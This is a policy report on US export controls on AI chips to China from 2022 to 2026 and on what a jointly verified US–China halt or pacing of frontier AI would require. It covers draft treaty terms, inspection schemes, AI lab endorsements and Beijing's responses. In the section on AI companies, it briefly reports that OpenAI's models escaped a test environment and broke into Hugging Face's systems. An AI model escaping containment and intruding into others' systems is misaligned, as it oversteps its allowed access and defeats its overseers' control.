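# US Chip Controls on China and the Prospects for a Jointly Verified AI Halt

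## What are the chip controls, and what are they for?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The best known are data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia. The restrictions also cover the machines used to make such chips and, since November 2026, renting computing power on chips in third countries.

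Some people who worry about the most capable ("frontier") AI systems want the United States and China to stop or slow the development of these systems together. A halt is an agreed stop, binding on both countries, to training AI systems above a set level of compute or capability. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. A halt would need China's agreement and verification, a way for each country to check that the other is complying. The chip controls affect the prospects for both agreement and verification, although US officials didn't design them for those purposes.

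Compute is the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H200 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Training a model with 10^26 operations would therefore take one H200 almost 8,000 years, or 30,000 of them working together about three months. In its January 2025 rules, the US government treated large clusters of chips as necessary for training the most advanced models, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, so a limit on chips is only a rough limit on AI. But chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, which makes them easier to withhold than ideas or data.

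### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and keeps a list of controlled goods. A company that wants to send a listed item to certain countries must apply for a licence, and officials from BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant it. Some applications face a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while others get "case-by-case review", in which officials weigh each application individually. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them a much wider range of goods.

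BIS decides which chips belong on the list using a score called total processing performance (TPP). The score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers the chip is handling. An H200 scores about 15,800.

US law applies to Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, an item from a foreign factory falls under American jurisdiction if its production involved certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS used the same reasoning to claim authority over Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis by Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy and colleagues for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives that example.

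The controls already include one-way inspections, in which American officials carry out "end-use checks" to see whether a foreign buyer is what it says it is. Under an October 2022 policy, if a host government's inaction delays a check for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on the Unverified List. After a further 60-day process, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List.

### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

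The first US controls, which stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, became public on 1 September 2022, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The general rule followed on 7 October, and BIS summarised it in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers now needed a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, or goods for a supercomputer. They also needed one to equip a Chinese factory making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or comparably advanced memory chips. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for factories owned by multinationals got case-by-case review. American citizens and companies also needed permission to help such factories.

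Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits in a package that it said would close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. From 17 November 2023 sellers also needed a licence to sell to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In December 2024 BIS tightened the controls a third time, extending its reach over foreign-made goods and adding more Chinese firms to the Entity List. According to Koren and colleagues at CSIS, the list grew by about 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, by 154 in 2023 and by 264 in 2024.

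In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Most companies had until 15 May to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

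Its handling of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip built to fit under the 2023 limits, was less steady. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China "for the indefinite future", because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. But in July officials assured Nvidia that it would get its licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their chip sales in China. *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a 'model'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the arrangement as a possible model for other industries.

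In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. BIS put the decision into law in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application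 states. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China and seven other places.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries picked up in the late summer. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced this in November without giving a reason, according to a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan (2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

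The dropped Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas units into its own worldwide requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could wonder whether the 2023 one still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies might have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. BIS added no new control, although some press coverage presented the guidance as closing a loophole. It also told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

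### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully serve a customer in Beijing using machines that were illegal to ship there.

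BIS acted against this on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Interim final rules bind while the public is still commenting on them, and this one took effect on 19 November. It makes permission to ship the chips depend on who will rent them, but still does not define renting as an export. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Officials will review applications case by case.

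Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That is about 760 H200s, or a fortieth of the cluster in the example above. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies on that scale after receiving its chips needs a licence too. Operators already doing so have 90 days to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show users of online shops and social media.

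Other provisions deal with the routes by which chips reach China:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion (the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them). Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.
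- Chip factories must already presume that certain advanced designs are for AI data centres. Designers in countries subject to the AI-chip licence requirement now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.
- Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export system.

The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. BIS presents the remote-access provision as a "logical extension" of existing controls. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call BIS's assertion about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Beijing promised "necessary measures" in reply, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

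Under Executive Order 14434, the US government now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence", so the older term does not appear in the rule's new provisions. An "SI chip" in a federal document is an AI chip, even though researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability.

### What officials have said the controls are for

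The oldest stated purpose is to keep American technology out of China's armed forces and security services. In October 2022 BIS said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers for weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human rights abuses. Four years later the concern is much the same, though it now includes cyber-espionage and disinformation. A general-purpose model can help with military work whoever trains it, so controls aimed at military uses also restrict civilian companies.

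Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a broader purpose three weeks before the first rule. Sullivan (2022) said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but that this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced chips: "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that BIS repeated the phrase when it briefed the public on the October rule. The export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf, speaking to ChinaTalk, called the speech "a transformational document". Sullivan also described export controls as a "new strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries, citing their use against Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

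Trump's officials still wanted a lead over China, but a smaller one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell Chinese developers chips "one step ahead of what they can build" so that they would become "addicted" to American technology, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral carried in July 2025. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had discarded, but with a commercial motive added.

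The controls have also served as leverage in trade talks. Asked why the government had reversed itself on the H20, Bessent told Bloomberg that the ban had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where American and Chinese officials had met that spring. A month earlier he had told Congress there was no quid pro quo. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries depend on, and Washington wanted those exports resumed. A similar exchange followed in the autumn of 2025, when BIS extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China answered with sweeping rare-earth rules, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. In November 2026 BIS extended the US suspension to 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A week later it issued the remote-access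 rule. The Treasury, whose secretary had led the trade talks, wrote that rule with the National Security Council, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

This broke with custom. Koren and colleagues at CSIS write that export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips". "Never" may be too strong, but Export Compliance Daily likewise reported that the United States had historically kept national-security controls out of trade negotiations. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make them negotiable and had "finally succeeded". In the CSIS account, governments used to adjust controls when a threat grew or shrank, when technology advanced, or when an adversary changed its behaviour. A verified Chinese commitment to stop training frontier systems would arguably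 be a change in behaviour, so even someone who opposes bargaining over the controls could accept easing them in response to a halt. Easing them in exchange for rare earths is harder to reconcile with the older practice.

None of these purposes is to halt AI development. The November rule comes closest, since BIS says outright that it is meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. But a halt would bind developers in both countries, whoever made their chips, while the controls leave American developers free to train whatever they like. The January 2026 conditions even protect American developers' chip supply. The controls also aren't tied to any demand about AI, and in these rules and speeches, no American official offers Beijing chips in return for a limit on training. Washington has asked for rare earths and a share of the revenue in exchange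 for chips.

The controls could still affect the prospects for a halt, though nobody designed them for that purpose, and people who want a halt can interpret the record in opposite ways. One interpretation is that the controls give the United States leverage, meaning the ability to change a rival's choice by making refusal less attractive or agreement more so. China wants the chips, the United States can supply or withhold them, and the bargains of 2025 showed that Washington is willing to trade. The other interpretation is that the controls make China less likely to trust an American proposal for a halt. The US government has said it wants the largest possible lead, so if it proposed that both sides stop while it was ahead, Chinese officials would have every reason to see the proposal as another way to keep China behind.

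## What would a jointly verified halt require?

Whether Beijing would accept a halt depends on its terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods will kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that many of their numbers are guesses, but the draft is detailed enough to show what each country would have to give up.

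### A treaty built around chips

The United States and China would run the agreement together, as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Either could also veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The limits on training depend on how many operations a training run takes:

- Up to 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must open their code and data to review beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
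- Above 10^24, training is illegal, with possible exemptions for such things as medical technology and self-driving cars.
- Models that predate the treaty may receive up to 10^23 operations of further training.

A training run at the treaty's limit would need only 300 H200s for about three months, a hundredth of the cluster in the earlier example. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by then. Companies in both countries would therefore have to stop training models at a scale they already reach. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous and because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year.

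To enforce the limits, the two governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. H100s are about as fast as H200s, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This is a very small cluster; the US remote-access rule of November 2026 applies at a threshold about 47 times higher. With 16 H100s, a developer could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

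Each government would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and submit a register of them, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. Inspectors would check everything later against this register, called the baseline declaration. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

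Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. The United States could therefore keep its current restrictions on machines but would have to give up most of its restrictions on chips.

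Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference (running finished models), which the treaty allows. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the jobs the operator had declared. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables could also make a data centre unfit for training. Where inspectors couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Remote checks through devices on the chips might replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years.

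The technical body would monitor or ban research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and more advanced ways of making them, because progress in these areas would weaken the limits. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. China might find the restrictions on chipmaking research hardest to accept, because its chipmakers are trying to catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks, but a Chinese official could as easily conclude that the treaty would preserve that lead.

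### Refusing, cheating and leaving

Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and could face sanctions. A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site. If the Council found a violation, it could order the offender to surrender hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that time would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

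These provisions look more useful against third countries than between the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep their spy agencies and satellites, but each would have to rely on its own means of coercion against a nuclear-armed rival. The withdrawal clause has the same problem. Scher and colleagues themselves mention North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

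### Inspectors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), who work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, propose a simpler approach. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read (but not alter) internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips. AI companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, and the inspectors could have AI agents search it for violations. This approach would not need devices that can monitor chips without exposing trade secrets and that a hostile government can't defeat, which sceptics often say must exist before any deal with China.

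Inspectors who can see a lab's work can check more detailed rules than inspectors who only count computing operations. For example, they could enforce limits on how long AI agents may do AI research unsupervised, or on which skills a company may train into a model. Whole-lab inspection is therefore suitable for pacing AI development as well as halting it.

Such inspection would also reveal far more about how a company builds its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway: researchers change employers, spies can bribe or coerce insiders, and no company can keep a determined state out of its networks. They are probably right that the secrets are hard to keep, but inspection would still expose much more than theft does. A thief gets fragments, often late, and the company can try to prevent further thefts, whereas an inspector would see nearly everything as it happened. Neither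 side could make much use of what it learned during a halt, but if the halt collapsed, both would resume racing with knowledge of the other's methods.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see the code and data of medium-sized training runs, under supervision, and sensitive sites such as military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But each government would give the other a list of the locations of nearly all its AI computing power. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips in a few known places are easier to disable, but a military planner would also see those places as targets.

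Whole-lab inspection needs less preparation, at least at known companies. Under Choussat and Khoja's plan, inspectors would still have to rule out secret projects elsewhere. They would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips declared by known projects, then check satellite images and electricity use. This plan therefore also needs a baseline declaration, and smuggled chips could undermine it.

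The MIRI draft requires much more to be in place beforehand, including monitors in chip factories, new laws in each country and room in declared data centres for chips from smaller sites. It outlines a gradual route in which the two governments would first make limited declarations of their chips, then exchange confidential reports on data centres and give notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

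### What the AI companies have endorsed

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. An early tally that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that about 10 per cent of Anthropic employees signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google.

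OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House. Anthropic supported the letter outright and pointed to its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software.

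The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a real pause would require several well-funded companies near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. In 2023, an open letter asked all AI companies to pause for six months. None did, according to Lawfare, because no company could be confident that the others would follow. In June, OpenAI also called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

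By September both companies had gone further. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible". In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce mandatory safety standards for continued development. None of this endorses the MIRI treaty, and Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the July letter was still "softpedaling". But the companies and MIRI agree that nobody will slow down much unless they can check on the others.

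### Three kinds of trust

Choussat and Khoja write that mutual inspection would not have to rely on goodwill or trust, but this is true only of trust that the other side will comply. Before agreeing to a halt, each government would also want to believe that the other proposed it for the sake of safety and will keep its promises in later years.

Verification can replace most of the trust in compliance, but how much depends on how many chips a cheat needs to hide. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about twelve days, and 100 would pass it in four months. A cheat could therefore break the rule without much risk of discovery.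 Catching up with the frontier in secret would take much longer, since a 10^26 run would occupy 1,000 chips for more than three years. The low limit therefore leaves a margin for undetected cheating, although better algorithms would shrink it if research continued in secret. Anthropic has also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, as To Vima reported.

No inspector can check why a government proposed a halt. The motive might not matter if a halt hurt both sides equally, and China could then accept a cynical American offer as long as American companies really stopped. But the same rule can hurt the country ahead in AI and the country behind by different amounts, so Chinese officials would want to know what the Americans hoped to gain.

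Before AI talks planned for September 2026, a post from China's state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles, quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The two sides should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies. The think tank replies that Washington has mostly met the second condition, since it forced Anthropic to withdraw models for weeks and had OpenAI limit a release. But it did this under a secret framework, and rules that Chinese officials can't read are poor evidence of American sincerity. An open slowdown of American AI development, together with an offer of mutual inspection, would be better evidence, and Choussat and Khoja suggest this order of events.

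Inspectors can establish that a country is complying today, and expelling them would give its rival some warning, but they can't make the country keep complying. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches with which each country could permanently shut down the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them. These would make a promise harder to break, so a government could rely less on trusting its rival to keep it. However, the government would have to give its rival the same power over its own chips and trust it not to use that power without cause. Scher and colleagues left both ideas out of their draft.

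A halt would also depend on promises that have little to do with training. For example, China would need to believe that the United States would keep approving chip sales, but Washington reversed its H20 policy within three months in 2025. Each side would have to trust the other not to exploit what its inspectors learned.

### Is self-interest enough?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the two countries need "mutual self-interest" rather than mutual trust. Both would suffer if people lost control of an advanced AI system. The Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos in China could threaten its rule. The party therefore has a selfish reason to ask what the United States is doing about the danger.

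This is a convincing argument for talking. The think tank proposes an emergency line for AI incidents, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Most of these carry little risk even if the other side behaves badly. The think tank even argues that the United States might gain from publishing safety research even if China didn't do the same, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer.

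A halt would require giving up much more, and the argument that self-interest would support one has a gap. According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese leaders probably believe that they have their own AI companies under control and that the greatest danger comes from an American company in a hurry. That belief would give them a selfish reason to want American companies to stop, but not Chinese ones. They might accept a joint halt in order to stop the Americans, but verification would then matter a great deal, since each side would still be better off cheating. Self-interest would support a joint halt best if both governments feared their own AI systems as much as the other's. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain "always under human control", which is much weaker than saying that China's own developers should stop.

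American officials face a similar problem. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in the talks, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese offer to stop under inspection would answer that objection if it is the real one, but would make no difference if the administration simply wants to keep racing. Beijing has no way of checking which is true.

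## How has the Chinese government responded to the controls?

Chinese officials have protested against the controls and retaliated against some of them, but in 2026 they also opened regular talks with the United States about AI. Xi Jinping's statements carry the most weight, and lower officials often judge American actions by whether they fit the "consensus" that Xi has reached with an American president. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) answers US trade measures and runs China's own export controls, so it can carry out what it threatens. Foreign ministry spokespeople give the government's position at regular briefings but have no power over trade. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, has no formal authority, but its posts frequently signal official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*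 (2026).

### Protests and threats

Both ministries responded to the remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Chinese officials use "long-arm jurisdiction" for American laws that apply to people and goods outside the United States, such as the foreign direct product rules. Guo said that Washington had repeatedly overstretched national security and was interfering with trade between China and other countries, and that China would respond with "necessary steps".

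MOFCOM's *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026), published that evening, contains much the same complaints as Guo's remarks but a firmer threat. The ministry said that the American action departed from the important consensus between the two presidents and disrupted the global semiconductor supply chain. It urged the United States to return to settling differences through consultation. The ministry, which would have to design any countermeasures, said China would take them if Washington insisted on going its own way.

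MOFCOM did not say which part of the presidents' consensus the rule had breached. It had made almost the same accusation in August about American restrictions on telecoms equipment, so the accusation is partly boilerplate. But it suggests that Beijing expects the trade truce to cover new chip controls, whether or not Washington agreed to that.

Neither ministry mentioned AI safety in these replies or threatened to call off the AI talks, although China had suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

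MOFCOM had responded similarly in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies for "distillation", or training a model on another model's output. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry called the American approach "AI hegemony" and a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It threatened all necessary measures but asked for more dialogue about AI in the same statement, so an angry statement from MOFCOM is poor evidence that Beijing wants to stop talking.

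### Retaliation

China's strongest countermeasures have been restrictions on exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers can't easily buy elsewhere. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS tightened the chip controls for the third time, MOFCOM banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven rare earths, this time in response to American tariffs.

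MOFCOM's rare-earth rules of October 2025, its answer to the American controls on subsidiaries, went much further. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell goods to another foreign country if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This was the kind of long-arm jurisdiction that Chinese officials had condemned for years. The rules worked, at least for a time. Washington suspended its own rule in return, and the trade truce now runs to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

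China has also put pressure on Nvidia. The country's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of the company on 9 December 2024, a week after the same round of American controls. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Nvidia is an odd target for retaliation, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the industry's best-known critic of the controls (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The pressure makes more sense if the government also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

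China's most recent large package of countermeasures did not concern chips, but it illustrates what MOFCOM means by the term. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a summary by a Japanese centre for export-control advice, describes five measures that China announced on 5 August 2026. They responded to American restrictions on drones, routers and other telecoms equipment, and to an import ban on 43 more Chinese companies over alleged forced labour. The measures included tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States, sanctions on seven American companies, and China's first national-security investigation of foreign trade, which covers printers and copiers. China also stopped American certification bodies from periodically inspecting factories that make goods for the Chinese market. Those inspections concern product standards and have no military importance, but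 a verified halt would depend on foreign inspectors keeping their access during disputes like this one.

### China's own list of restricted technology

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed their own controls on exports of AI technology. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

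One part, a registration requirement, applied at once and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Anyone who sells or licenses a listed technology abroad must first register the deal with MOFCOM, naming the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. The requirement also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology. Registration is not a licence, and companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The Chinese AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an article that explains the annex to the announcement item by item.

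The annex defines the AI technologies quite precisely. Exporters would need a licence for:

- models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and models in the world's top ten on mainstream public tests;
- advanced AI agents, such as systems in which at least 60 agents work at once;
- designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or finer, and advanced chip packaging;
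- the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips.

China would ban some exports outright, including AI-driven methods of generating malicious code and models trained on what the government classes as "core data".

Two of these thresholds have American precedents. The 2022 controls on chip factories began at 16 or 14 nanometres, and the abandoned Diffusion Rule applied to the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. So officials in both countries have tried to define a powerful model by the compute used to train it. Any halt of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would have to do the same. However, the Chinese figure is a hundred times higher than the limit in their treaty, and under the list a Chinese company could train a model of any size at home and would need permission only to send the technology abroad.

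Token Runner presents the list as China's answer to the American chip controls. MOFCOM denies this. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson said that the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country, and that the ministry had adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001. The solar and biomedical items suggest wider motives than retaliation for the chip controls, including keeping Chinese technology out of foreign hands. The spokesperson also justified the list by noting that all the major economies control such technologies to some degree. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the complaint that Washington "abuses" export controls harder to sustain on principle.

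The exemptions are generous. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet, and technology already in the public domain would stay unrestricted. Companies would get an automatic licence to release a model openly, to build and run their own data centres abroad, or to have their chips made in foreign factories. Chinese developers use the last two to get around the American controls, and MOFCOM has taken care not to obstruct either route.

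### What Beijing says it wants from AI governance

Xi announced China's general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. He did so a day after BIS first tightened the chip limits, although Chinese officials must have begun drafting the initiative earlier. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop and use it, whatever the country's size or political system. It also opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. China has therefore combined its call for human control with an objection to chip controls for at least three years.

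In October 2026, the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) repeated that China wanted to discuss AI with other countries on the basis of "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit" (quoted in Chinese by CCTV News) and to work with them on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. The spokesperson also repeated that China would help developing countries build up their own AI, and said that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, would find it easier to obtain Chinese technology.

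China also wants a part in writing the rules. Yuyuantantian argued in CCTV News' *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) that standards drawn up under American leadership without Chinese participation would hardly win wide acceptance. It complained that Western AI safety researchers form an elite circle that constantly discusses China with few Chinese people taking part. These objections have some merit, since Americans wrote both of the inspection schemes in the previous section. Beijing would be less likely to accept a halt agreement drafted entirely by Americans.

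Chinese officials' references to "human control" give supporters of a halt only modest help, because they don't imply a limit on how large or capable an AI system may become. Officials have used the phrase about decisions to launch nuclear weapons, about military AI and, in the October announcement, about tools for writing malicious code. In each case, the phrase means that a person should stay in charge of what an AI system does.

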